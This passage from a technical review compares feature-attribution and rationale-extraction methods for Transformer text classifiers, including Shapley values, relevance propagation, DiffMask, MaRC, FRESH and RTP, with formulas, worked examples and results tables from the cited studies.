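The Shapley formula doesn't define what it means for a word to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes two methods, replacing absent features with reference values and averaging over inputs that share the features still present. The two agree only if the features are statistically independent, which words in a sentence are not, so the same classifier can have two different sets of exact Shapley values. If "superb" is removed from "the acting is superb", the first method can put [PAD] in its place, while the second averages over the words that people write there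 in real texts, many of them opinions.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each layer divides the amount it receives, called relevance, among its inputs. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix *W*, the usual rule is

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iW_{ij}}{\sum_k x_kW_{kj}}\,R_j$$

If an output of 2 is the sum of 3 from "superb" and −1 from "thin", relevance propagation divides a relevance of 2 into 3 and −1. The total stays the same, a property called conservation. Like an ordinary gradient, the method needs one forward pass and one backward pass.

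The linear rule is not enough for the steps where a Transformer multiplies, exponentiates or normalises its own hidden vectors. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found in *XAI for Transformers* that conservation fails in layer normalisation and attention heads when gradient times input is used there.

Layer normalisation is the worse of the two. Multiplying a vector by 1.01 before normalisation leaves the result almost unchanged, since normalisation removes differences of scale. Gradient times input, added up over a vector, measures the effect of exactly this kind of rescaling, so its total nearly vanishes:

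$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

Here *x* and *y* are the numbers before and after normalisation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 of the relevance is left.

Attention heads are difficult to handle because they multiply value vectors by attention weights, and both depend on the words. The toy classifier contains such a product in the term −*ab*. Passing a relevance of 1 back through the sum gives 1 to *a*, 1 to *b* and −1 to the product. Gradient times input then passes the full −1 to each factor, counting it twice, so each word ends up with 0.

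Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants. The remaining operations are linear, so the usual rule applies. If *a* were the attention weight in the toy example, *b* would receive the whole −1, leaving "acting" with 1 and "superb" with 0. The total is right, but the scores leave out each word's effect on the attention weights, a limitation that gradients seemed to remove. Implementing the method takes a few changes to the model's code to stop gradients from flowing through the constants. Ordinary gradient times input then gives the relevance scores, usually a little faster than before.

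Two new relevance propagation rules, one for attention and one for layer normalisation, were tested on Transformer classifiers by replacing every token with an unknown-word token, then restoring the real tokens from the highest score down. A good ranking makes the probability of the correct class rise early. On film-review sentences, the area under the probability curve was 0.664 for a random order, 0.713 for attention rollout, 0.847 for gradient times input and 0.908 with both new rules. Most of the gain came from the layer normalisation rule, which reached 0.907 alone, compared with 0.855 for the attention rule. Using both rules gave the best result on all seven text datasets, but the comparison didn't include Integrated Gradients, LIME or Shapley values.

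It did include a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, which scored 0.821 on the same sentences. This was one of two related methods they published in 2021. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) describes the first as a form of rollout that weights attention by a combination of gradients and relevance, and the second as dropping the relevance and keeping only positive products of attention and gradient. Ali and colleagues tested the second, which discards evidence against the label, as Grad-SAM does.

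AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, passes relevance through the attention weights as well. It splits a product's relevance equally between the two factors. In the toy classifier, each word receives −0.5 from the product and ends up with 0.5. For the softmax, Achtibat and colleagues use

$$R_i^{\text{in}}=x_i\Bigl(R_i^{\text{out}}-s_i\sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Bigr)$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is a scaled dot product and *s<sub>i</sub>* the attention weight it produces. In the earlier example, [CLS] attended only to "superb" and "thin", with dot products of 2 and 0 and weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Suppose that a relevance of 0.6 arrives at the weight for "superb" and none at the other. "Superb" then passes on 2 × (0.6 − 0.88 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14 and "thin" passes on 0. The missing 0.46 goes to a bias term that belongs to no word. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax over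 *n* zeros still outputs 1/*n* for each position, so part of its output doesn't come from the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that the softmax rule is the same as ordinary gradient times input for that step, so AttnLRP too can run as a modified gradient computation.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) objects that equal splitting depends on how a programmer groups the multiplications. Take 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the last factor gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the first factor gets 12 instead. Both groupings compute the same function, and removing any factor would lower the output by 24 in either case. Integrated Gradients doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the function. The objection is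 less serious for BERT because the softmax between the two matrix multiplications in an attention head prevents anyone from regrouping them directly.

### Masks found by optimisation

All the methods so far score each word, and choosing a rationale is a separate, later step. Another approach is to search for the smallest set of words that keeps the prediction the same. In the toy classifier, that set is one word, either "acting" or "superb".

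De Cao and colleagues call the flaw in this approach hindsight bias. A model may have used a word even if dropping it doesn't change the prediction. In their example, a model decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 gives the same answer as the full sequence, so the search keeps one 8 and discards the rest. But the model could not have reached nearly perfect accuracy without counting both digits.

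DiffMask uses the hidden vectors that the model computes while processing the full text to decide which tokens to drop.

1. The trained model processes the text, and DiffMask collects the hidden vectors up to a chosen layer.
2. A small classifier at each layer votes to keep or drop each token. One vote to drop a token is enough.
3. DiffMask replaces the dropped tokens with a learned baseline vector *b* and runs the model again.
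4. Training adjusts the small classifiers and *b*, but not the model, to keep as few tokens as possible while the output stays close to the original.

If *z<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a token that DiffMask keeps and 0 for one it drops, the objective over all training texts is

$$\min\sum_x\sum_i z_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad D\bigl(f(x)\,\|\,f(\hat x)\bigr)\le m,\qquad \hat x_i=z_ix_i+(1-z_i)\,b$$

*D* measures the difference between the two outputs, and *m* is the largest difference allowed. During training, DiffMask draws *z<sub>i</sub>* from a distribution between 0 and 1 that can give exactly 0 while still letting gradients flow. The final score is the probability that *z<sub>i</sub>* is not 0. In the review, the classifier at the input might drop "is", but DiffMask could drop "thin" only after a later layer had related it to the rest of the sentence.

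De Cao and colleagues could work out the correct scores for the hidden vectors in the digit task, which used a small recurrent network. DiffMask's average divergence from those scores was 0.00, compared with 0.27 for both Integrated Gradients and the exact search. On a sentiment task with BERT-base, F1 was 37.9 per cent on full texts and 38.3 per cent after DiffMask dropped 46.3 per cent of the tokens. Accuracy therefore held up overall, though individual predictions may have changed. DiffMask could drop determiners, pronouns and punctuation from all the texts, but usually kept adjectives and nouns. It could also drop [CLS] and [SEP] from the input, but gave their hidden vectors the highest importance scores. In a BERT-large question-answering model, it took 13 to 16 layers to discard a hotel name that was a plausible wrong answer in one passage.

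DiffMask protects against hindsight bias by training its small classifiers across many texts. When De Cao and colleagues instead optimised a separate mask for each text, the result resembled that of the exact search. But classifiers trained this way might learn which kinds of word usually matter in the dataset and miss what matters in an unusual text.

Brinner and Zarrieß do optimise a separate mask for each text. Their method, MaRC, gives each word a value λ between 0 and 1 and blends its vector with that of [PAD]. It produces two versions of the text, one that keeps the rationale and one that keeps everything else:

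$$\tilde x=\lambda x+(1-\lambda)b,\qquad \tilde x^{c}=(1-\lambda)x+\lambda b$$

MaRC then minimises

$$-\mathcal{L}(\tilde x,c)+\mathcal{L}(\tilde x^{c},c)+\Omega_\lambda+\Omega_\sigma$$

where 𝓛 is the log-probability of class *c*. The first term asks the rationale to support the class and the second asks the remaining text not to. In the toy example, the second term makes MaRC keep both words, because leaving either one out would keep the output at 1. The penalty Ω<sub>λ</sub> favours short rationales. The penalty Ω<sub>σ</sub> favours connected ones, by encouraging each word to influence the mask values of its neighbours. Such a mask might well include the "is" in "acting is superb" for the sake of continuity.

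MaRC needs hundreds of forward and backward passes per text, which take two to three minutes with BERT-base on modern hardware. The table lists approximate computational requirements, using Brinner and Zarrieß's settings where a method is configurable.

| Method | Nine words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | the same |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 points | 50 forward, 50 backward | the same |
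| Leave-one-out | 10 forward | 501 forward |
| LIME, 50 copies | 50 forward | 50 forward, though more would help |
| Shapley sampling, 25 orders | 225 forward | 12,500 forward |
| Relevance propagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | the same |
| DiffMask | 1 forward, after training | the same |
| MaRC | hundreds forward and backward | the same |

### Does any method win?

No method is best on every task and model. Chrysostomou and Aletras cite Atanasova and colleagues, who found in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) that each method's faithfulness varied between datasets. They also found LIME less faithful than gradient-based methods for large language models. In the ERASER benchmark, by contrast, LIME had higher comprehensiveness than gradients on six of seven datasets.

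Brinner and Zarrieß compared MaRC with older methods on film reviews, using one BERT-base classifier that was 96.5 per cent accurate. The table gives plausibility as token F1 and span F1. Span F1 counts a human-marked passage as found if the text it shares with the method's passage is more than half of the text that either passage covers. For three of the methods, the table shows results for both ways of combining the 768 numbers per token.

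| Method | Token F1 | Span F1 | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Leaving out five tokens at a time | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| Saliency, length | 0.435 | 0.040 | 0.132 | 0.287 |
| Saliency, sum | 0.425 | 0.076 | 0.260 | 0.246 |
| Gradient times input, length | 0.436 | 0.040 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| Gradient times input, sum | 0.425 | 0.084 | 0.239 | 0.248 |
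| Integrated Gradients, length | 0.428 | 0.036 | 0.122 | 0.274 |
| Integrated Gradients, sum | 0.431 | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.428 | 0.079 | close to 0 | 0.728 |

MaRC agrees best with human annotations, and Shapley sampling has by far the highest comprehensiveness. Brinner and Zarrieß point out that Shapley sampling has an advantage on comprehensiveness because it scores words by almost the same procedure as the test, replacing them with [PAD] and restoring them. MaRC has an advantage on span F1 because a penalty steers it towards connected passages. Without that penalty, its span F1 fell to 0.091, while its comprehensiveness rose slightly to 0.535.

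The two rows for Integrated Gradients may be the most useful result in the table. Adding up the 768 numbers for each token, instead of taking the length of the vector they form, nearly doubled comprehensiveness, from 0.274 to 0.528. This difference is bigger than the one between Integrated Gradients and LIME. Reporting only the method's name is therefore not enough, because the way the numbers are combined can decide the outcome of a comparison.

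A more recent comparison by You and colleagues includes relevance propagation. They fine-tuned BERT-base on film-review sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDB), and compared methods on two measures, both of which are better when higher. The first is the correlation between a method's scores and leave-one-out scores. The second, which this report calls separation, is the average output when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first, minus the average output when the highest-scoring tokens are removed first. They use the name CP-LRP for the approach of Ali and colleagues, which holds the attention weights constant.

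| Method | SST, correlation | SST, separation | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Both kinds of relevance propagation clearly beat rollout and Integrated Gradients, but it is less clear which of the two is better. CP-LRP agrees much more with leave-one-out on SST, but AttnLRP separates the tokens slightly better there, and on IMDB their correlations are almost equal. You et al. prefer CP-LRP and attribute AttnLRP's lower correlation to the softmax rule, since removing that rule helped most in the middle and later layers. However, leave-one-out is a questionable standard. On IMDB, its separation is less than half that of either relevance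 method, perhaps because reviewers repeat their opinions in long reviews, so removing one word changes little.

Integrated Gradients did about as badly as possible in this comparison, yet it was among the better methods in Brinner and Zarrieß's comparison, which also used BERT-base and film reviews. The difference could come from the baseline, the way each token's numbers are combined, or the measures used. In addition, You and colleagues rescale each text's scores to add up to 1, which reverses the sign of every score if the total is negative. These reversals would push an average correlation towards zero.

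Other recent claims that one method is best come from that method's own developers. Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP is more faithful than the alternatives, including methods that alter the input, but they tested it mainly on large generative and image models. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) reports that its method, which scores tokens by contrasting a model's internal activations, did on average 1.74 times as well as the second-best method on one deletion measure for Llama-2 text classifiers. Its BERT experiment on news topics compared the method only with five others that use attention or activations, so it provides little evidence about Shapley sampling or relevance propagation.

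The usual measures can also miss a method's bias towards particular words or positions. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested for this bias on BERT and ModernBERT. On a task that the models had failed to learn well, plain gradients had the strongest bias, but their sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores were both 0.00 and did not reveal it.

Some disagreement between methods is unavoidable. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which six methods explained the same predictions on four tasks, and the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which explanation is correct usually makes little sense, because each method measures something slightly different. This argument is persuasive for Shapley values computed with two different definitions of absence, but less so for raw attention and rollout, which have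 done worse than the better gradient and deletion methods in most of these comparisons.

If no method is best for a whole dataset, researchers can choose one for each text. Chrysostomou and Aletras score a text with six methods, including attention, Integrated Gradients and LIME, and take the highest-scoring words from each as a candidate rationale. They mask each candidate and keep the one whose removal changes the model's output most. They can use the same procedure to choose the rationale's length, up to a fixed limit, and whether it is made of scattered words or one continuous stretch.

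The next table compares the best single method, using a fixed length and scattered words, with choosing the method, length and word arrangement separately for each text. Chrysostomou and Aletras rescale both measures to between 0 and 1 and reverse sufficiency, so higher is better for both in this table.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, fixed | Comprehensiveness, chosen | Sufficiency, fixed | Sufficiency, chosen |
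|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| MultiRC | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| AG News | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Choosing only the method, with length and type fixed, already gives comprehensiveness scores of 0.57, 0.59, 0.41 and 0.84, so most of the gain comes from that choice. Part of the gain is built in, because the procedure selects the rationale whose removal has the largest effect, which is almost what comprehensiveness measures. Sufficiency is a more independent check, and it fell on two of the four datasets. On Evidence Inference, a fixed method that selects one continuous stretch reached 0.85, far above the 0.49 from choosing the method, length and type. The procedure also runs all six scoring methods on every text, so it takes more computation than any one of them.

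## How is a Transformer trained to select the text it predicts from?

Scoring methods analyze a trained classifier and often disagree about which words it used. A select-then-predict model avoids this problem by giving the predictor only the words that a selector keeps. The selector is hard to train, though, because it has to learn which words to keep when the labels only mark a whole review as positive or negative.

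### The training objective

Let *X* be the token vectors of a text with *n* tokens. The mask *M* is a list of *n* ones and zeros, with a one for each token that the selector keeps. The selector gives each token a probability of being kept and draws *M* from these probabilities. The predictor receives *M* ⊙ *X*, which is *X* with the dropped tokens blanked out. Training adjusts both models to minimise the average, over masks and texts, of

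$$\mathcal{L}\bigl(\mathrm{pred}(M\odot X),y\bigr)+\lambda_1\max\Bigl(0,\frac{|M|}{n}-d\Bigr)+\lambda_2\sum_{t=2}^{n}\frac{|m_t-m_{t-1}|}{n-1}$$

Here 𝓛 is the task loss, which is large when the predictor gives the correct label *y* a low probability. The λ<sub>1</sub> term penalises a rationale that takes up more than a share *d* of the text. The λ<sub>2</sub> term penalises fragmented rationales by counting how often the mask switches between neighbouring tokens. Lei and colleagues, who introduced this design, penalised every kept word. The version with an allowance *d* comes from *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020).

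With *d* = 0.2 and both λ set to 1, keeping "acting" and "superb" from the nine-word review selects 0.222 of the text, which gives a penalty of 0.022. The mask switches three times, which adds 3/8 = 0.375, for a total of 0.397. Keeping "acting is superb" selects 0.333 of the text, which gives a penalty of 0.133, and the mask switches once, which adds 1/8 = 0.125, for a total of 0.258. The whole phrase therefore has the lower total penalty, even though it is longer.

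This objective doesn't require the rationale to include all the evidence. If "superb" is enough to predict the label, the selector can drop "acting" without making the prediction worse. A three-player version by Yu and colleagues (2019) adds a complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the dropped words. The selector is trained to make the complement predictor fail.

### Getting gradients through a yes-or-no choice

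If the selector gives "superb" a probability of 0.60 and keeps every token above 0.50, raising the probability to 0.61 changes neither the mask nor the loss, so the gradient is zero. At 0.50 the mask jumps from zero to one, and the gradient doesn't exist. Neither case gives a gradient that can train the selector. Averaging the loss over every possible mask would solve this, but it is impractical for long texts because nine words already have 512 masks and 500 words have about 10<sup>150</sup>.

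REINFORCE, the method that Lei and colleagues used, estimates the average from a few sampled masks. If *p*(*M*) is the selector's probability of drawing *M*, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the selector's parameters is

$$\mathbb{E}_{M}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(M)\,\nabla\log p(M)\bigr]$$

In effect, training makes masks with a large loss less likely. The gradient estimate is correct on average but noisy, because training uses one loss value to judge every choice in a mask. If a mask keeps "superb" and "the" and has a low loss, both words get the same credit. Jain and colleagues trained a Lei-style model on film-review sentences from five random starting points, and its F1 ranged from 0.47 to 0.84.

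*Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (Wu, 2022) reviews the alternatives. The straight-through estimator uses the hard mask to compute the prediction, but computes gradients as if the rounding step had not happened. These gradients are biased but often work well in practice. A continuous relaxation replaces the hard choice with a smooth function, such as softmax. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so it cannot fully drop a token, but a variant called sparsemax can. For scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12, whereas sparsemax gives 1 and 0. Another variant, fusedmax, also discourages differences between the weights of neighbouring tokens, which makes the selections more connected.

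Gumbel-softmax combines sampling with relaxation. For a token with a keep probability *p*, the usual form is

$$m^{*}=\sigma\left(\frac{\log p-\log(1-p)+g_1-g_0}{\tau}\right)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>0</sub> are random numbers from a fixed distribution, and τ is a temperature. All the randomness is in the added noise, so gradients can flow through *p*. With *p* = 0.8 and noise that adds up to −2, the mask value is 0.29 at τ = 0.7 and 0.002 at τ = 0.1. Low temperatures give nearly hard masks but very uneven gradients. At higher temperatures, part of each dropped token still reaches the predictor during training, which stops at test time if the mask is then hard.

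### FRESH

Jain and colleagues avoid all of these methods with FRESH, which trains its parts separately:

1. They train a BERT classifier on full texts and use it only to score the tokens, by gradients or by the attention from [CLS] in the second-to-last layer.
2. They convert the scores into ones and zeros by keeping the top *k* per cent of tokens or the best contiguous stretch. These can serve as training labels for a separate selector or directly as the rationale.
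3. They train a new BERT classifier on the rationales alone.

The selector can be trained without gradients from the predictor. The scores in step 1 don't have to be faithful either, because they only determine which words the new classifier receives, so the doubts about attention weights matter much less here. Bad scores lead to a poor choice of words and a less accurate predictor, but the chosen words are still the only ones the predictor receives.

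The table gives each method's F1, averaged over the classes, when it keeps the top-scoring tokens. The percentage is the share of the text kept. Bastings, Aziz and Titov's relaxation-based model trains the selector and predictor together without REINFORCE.

| Method | SST, 20% | AG News, 20% | Evidence Inference, 10% | Movie Reviews, 30% | MultiRC, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
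| Lei-style model | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Relaxation-based model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.50 | not reported | 0.44 |
| FRESH, gradients | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| FRESH, attention | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

FRESH comes close to the full-text classifier on long reviews but loses 0.09 on SST, where 20 per cent of an average sentence is only three or four words. Its results were also more stable, ranging from 0.80 to 0.82 on SST with attention. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the jointly trained models, which tended to keep either all of the text or none of it. Jain and colleagues therefore cut these models' rationales to the set length at test time, whereas FRESH had trained at that length.

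The trained selector in step 2 is optional because it did no better than using the converted scores directly, but it can also learn from human rationales where these exist.

Jain and colleagues also asked people to label 100 film reviews from the rationales. They were right 92 per cent of the time with contiguous FRESH rationales and 84 per cent with random stretches of the same length. On MultiRC, the figures were 69 and 65 per cent. The rationales therefore helped readers somewhat, but film reviews are a weak test because almost any third of a review shows what the reviewer thought.

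### Setting a target length with an information bottleneck

A length penalty is hard to tune, because it pushes every keep probability downwards and only the task loss pushes back. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, replace it with a target. Their selector is a BERT model that gives each sentence *j* a keep probability θ<sub>j</sub>, and training minimises the average of

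$$-\log q(y\mid M\odot X)+\beta\sum_j\left(\theta_j\log\frac{\theta_j}{\pi}+(1-\theta_j)\log\frac{1-\theta_j}{1-\pi}\right)$$

where *q* is the predictor's probability for the correct label and π is the share of sentences that a rationale should contain. The name comes from information theory, in which a bottleneck keeps as little information as possible about the input while still predicting the label.

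With π = 0.2, the penalty is zero for a sentence whose keep probability is 0.2. At 0.9 the penalty is 1.15, so the selector should raise a sentence's probability that high only if keeping the sentence lowers the task loss by more than 1.15. At 0.02 the penalty is 0.15, so it also discourages dropping everything, which a length penalty does not. On BoolQ, with a target of 0.20, the bottleneck model kept 22 per cent of the sentences on average, while a model with a length penalty kept 4 per cent.

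Paranjape and colleagues found REINFORCE unstable and trained with Gumbel-softmax at a temperature of 0.7. Each cell in the table below gives the task F1, then the token F1 of the rationales, both out of 100. The length-penalty model has an allowance similar to Jain and colleagues' *d*.

| Dataset | Full text | Length penalty | Information bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 / 33.7 | 83.3 / 41.6 | 84.7 / 42.7 |
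| MultiRC | 66.8 / 29.1 | 61.7 / 21.7 | 62.1 / 24.9 |
| Movie Reviews | 91.0 / 35.1 | 81.8 / 22.8 | 84.0 / 27.5 |
| BoolQ | 65.6 / 11.8 | 63.7 / 10.7 | 65.2 / 12.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 52.1 / 6.4 | 44.7 / 5.1 | 46.3 / 6.9 |

The bottleneck scores higher than the length penalty in every cell, mostly by small margins. But the full-text column, which presumably counts the whole text as the rationale, has a higher token F1 than either selector on MultiRC and Movie Reviews.

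The objective may also matter less than the unit of selection. When Paranjape and colleagues switched to selecting single words, with a recurrent network on top of BERT, task F1 on Movie Reviews rose to 93.5 with the bottleneck and 92.0 with the length penalty. The switch raised F1 by about 10 points, while changing the objective made a difference of 1.5, but the switch changed the network as well as the unit.

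### Where the mask must act

A select-then-predict model is meant to predict only from the words it selects, so the dropped words must not reach the predictor. In a Transformer, whether they do depends on where the model applies the mask.

Suppose a layer has already given "superb" the vector 0.7 *v*(superb) + 0.3 *v*(thin), and the mask then drops "thin" by setting the vector at its position to zero. The predictor still receives 0.3 *v*(thin) inside the vector for "superb". Brunner and colleagues found that, after BERT's last layer, a typical vector's own token accounted for only about a tenth of its sensitivity to the input. Most of the text could therefore leak through this way, and someone reading the rationale would see no sign of it.

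One safe option is to delete the dropped tokens before the predictor computes anything, as FRESH does by training its classifier on the extracted text. The other is to leave them in place but block attention to them in every head of every layer, as Paranjape and colleagues do in their predictor. The software adds a very large negative number to the dropped tokens' dot products, so that softmax gives them a weight of zero. Blocking only the last layer would not be enough, because "superb" could already have drawn on "thin" in an earlier one. A single unblocked head in an early layer would also let this happen.

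Blocking a token leaves a gap in the position numbers, so the predictor can still use the fact that "superb" was the ninth word. Deleting tokens and renumbering the rest removes that information.

The selector and predictor can share a network without leaking information from the unselected text to the predictor. In *FR* (2022), both use the same encoder parameters, but the selected text goes through the encoder again, on its own, before the prediction. Reusing the hidden vectors from the first pass over the full text would save time, but the prediction could then depend on unselected text.

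### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

If the mask is applied in the right place, the design guarantees only that, for a given selection, the predictor's output does not depend on what the dropped words were. When the input includes a question, as in BoolQ, the predictor usually receives the whole question, so the guarantee covers only the passage.

The selector, however, reads the whole text. Replacing "thin" with "brilliant" might change which words it selects, and that might change the label, even if neither word was ever in the rationale. The guarantee also doesn't mean that the predictor used every word it received. If it received "superb" and "acting", the label may have depended only on "superb".

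In the worst case, the selector predicts the label itself and encodes it in the words it selects. For example, it could select "the" from every negative review and "is" from every positive one. The predictor would learn this code and classify well using only the selected words, as guaranteed, but those words would not explain the label. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* lists this among the common faults of select-then-predict models and attributes the point to later work by Jacovi and Goldberg.

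Jain and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell why FRESH selected a particular rationale, or how the predictor uses it. FRESH selects words using the attention weights or gradients of another classifier, so explaining a selection depends on these scoring methods, which disagree with one another. The guarantee that the predictor receives only the selected words is useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a classifier could have used a name or a gender word, but the auditor needs to check the selector too.

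### Training a classifier that reads the whole text

Two designs give up the guarantee to keep the accuracy of a full-text classifier, and train that classifier to produce good rationales as well.

UNIREX, by Chan and colleagues, adds up three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\alpha_f\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}}+\alpha_p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{plaus}}$$

The task loss is computed on the full text. The faithfulness loss rewards high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, and computing it requires extra runs of the classifier. The plausibility loss trains the selector's token scores to match human rationales. The weights α<sub>f</sub> and α<sub>p</sub> control how much the faithfulness and plausibility losses count relative to the task loss.

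Picking the top *k* per cent of tokens still blocks gradients, so the faithfulness loss cannot directly train the selector's choice of tokens and mainly changes the classifier. If the selector has picked "acting is superb", training makes the classifier rely more on those words. When the selector and classifier share an encoder, the faithfulness loss also adjusts the layers from which the selector computes its scores. Chan and colleagues describe this as an approximation of end-to-end training.

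On five datasets, the best version of UNIREX beat the strongest earlier methods by an average of 32.9 per cent on a score that combines faithfulness, plausibility and task performance. The combined score doesn't show which of the three improved. UNIREX also trains directly for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so good results on those two measures are partly to be expected.

The self-training method of Brinner and Zarrieß, called RTP, needs no human rationales in its loss. It turns their earlier method, MaRC, which searches for a separate mask for each text, into something that a single BERT model can learn. In one pass, the model predicts the label from [CLS] and outputs two numbers per token and class, a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* and a width σ<sub>i</sub>. The mask value of token *j* is

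$$m_j=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\sum_i w_i\exp\left(-\frac{d(i,j)^2}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

where *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between the tokens. A penalty keeps the widths near 3, at which a token passes 72 per cent of its weight to its neighbours. If "acting" and "superb" each have a weight of 2 and "is" has −1, then "is" ends up with −1 + 2 × 1.43 ≈ 1.87, ignoring the other words, and a mask value of 0.87. The rationale becomes a phrase without a separate penalty for broken spans.

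As in MaRC, the model then processes two copies of the text, one blended towards [PAD] outside the rationale and the other blended inside it. Training rewards masks for which the model labels only the first copy correctly. Because the blending is continuous, gradients reach the mask without sampling. These losses update the model only through the pass that produced the mask, and its classification training uses only the original text. The model therefore doesn't learn to classify altered texts or to infer the label from which parts of the text were selected.

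The table shows results on the film reviews and on INAS, a set of 954 paper titles and abstracts about invasive species, each labelled by the hypothesis it addresses. The two-player model is a Lei-style model with BERT. Shapley sampling explains an ordinary BERT classifier.

| Dataset and method | Task F1 | AUPRC | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two-player | 0.930 | 0.516 | −0.024 | 0.210 |
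| Film reviews, Shapley sampling | 0.965 | 0.442 | −0.029 | 0.827 |
| Film reviews, RTP | 0.975 | 0.567 | −0.029 | 0.851 |
| INAS, two-player | 0.753 | 0.272 | −0.052 | 0.367 |
| INAS, Shapley sampling | 0.776 | 0.309 | −0.012 | 0.587 |
| INAS, RTP | 0.777 | 0.445 | 0.088 | 0.697 |

RTP kept the accuracy of an ordinary classifier and did best on every measure except sufficiency on INAS. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute its small lead in task F1 to chance. We would expect the two-player model's low comprehensiveness, because its objective does not require it to select all the evidence.

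The RTP paper claims that its training scheme ensures faithful rationales, which is too strong. The classifier reads every word, and nothing prevents it from using words outside the mask. The case that RTP's rationales are faithful therefore depends on the deletion tests, which closely resemble its training loss. RTP also made a small use of human rationales, to choose which version of the model to keep after training. Paranjape and colleagues tuned their models on human rationales too.

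### Texts longer than 512 tokens

All of these models have BERT's input limit. Selecting whole sentences doesn't remove it, because the selector still has to process the sentences it rejects. Jain and colleagues used only the abstracts of the articles in Evidence Inference. Paranjape and colleagues kept the full articles but first picked the passage that shared the most distinctive words with the question. Only 51.8 per cent of these passages contained any of the evidence that people had marked, so in nearly half the cases the selector could not find it.

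A Transformer built for long inputs can classify well and still give useless rationales. In *Finding the Needle in a Haystack*, Bujel, Caines and colleagues (2023) tested Longformer, which handles long texts by computing only some of the attention weights. They took the tokens that received the most attention from [CLS] in the last layer as the rationale, and compared this with their own model, which runs RoBERTa on each sentence separately. A small layer then scores all the tokens and averages their vectors, weighted by those scores. Training pushes the highest scores towards the document's label and the rest towards zero. The numbers below, all out of 100, are for film reviews with marked evidence.

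| Method | Task F1, positive / negative | Token F1, positive / negative |
|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 5.5 / 6.0 |
| Longformer, attention from [CLS] | 94.4 / 94.6 | 5.9 / 5.7 |
| Longformer with the scoring layer | 92.6 / 93.9 | 14.1 / 19.6 |
| RoBERTa by sentence with the scoring layer | 91.9 / 90.8 | 25.5 / 27.3 |

Longformer's attention was no better than random. Much of the improvement came from the scoring layer, and the rest came from reading one sentence at a time, perhaps because each token's vector then draws only on its own sentence. That restriction also reduced accuracy somewhat. On essays by learners of English, where the document label is a proficiency level, task F1 fell from about 89 to 81 in one dataset, with no clear gain in the rationales. Bujel and colleagues measured only plausibility. Their classifier averages over all the tokens, so low-rated tokens may still have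 affected its predictions.

*MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) restores a form of the guarantee for much longer texts. It cuts a document into overlapping excerpts, usually of 256 tokens, and encodes each one separately with RoBERTa. In the main version, a linear layer scores every excerpt for every class, and the document's score for each class is the highest score any excerpt receives, so with three classes, at most three excerpts determine the prediction.

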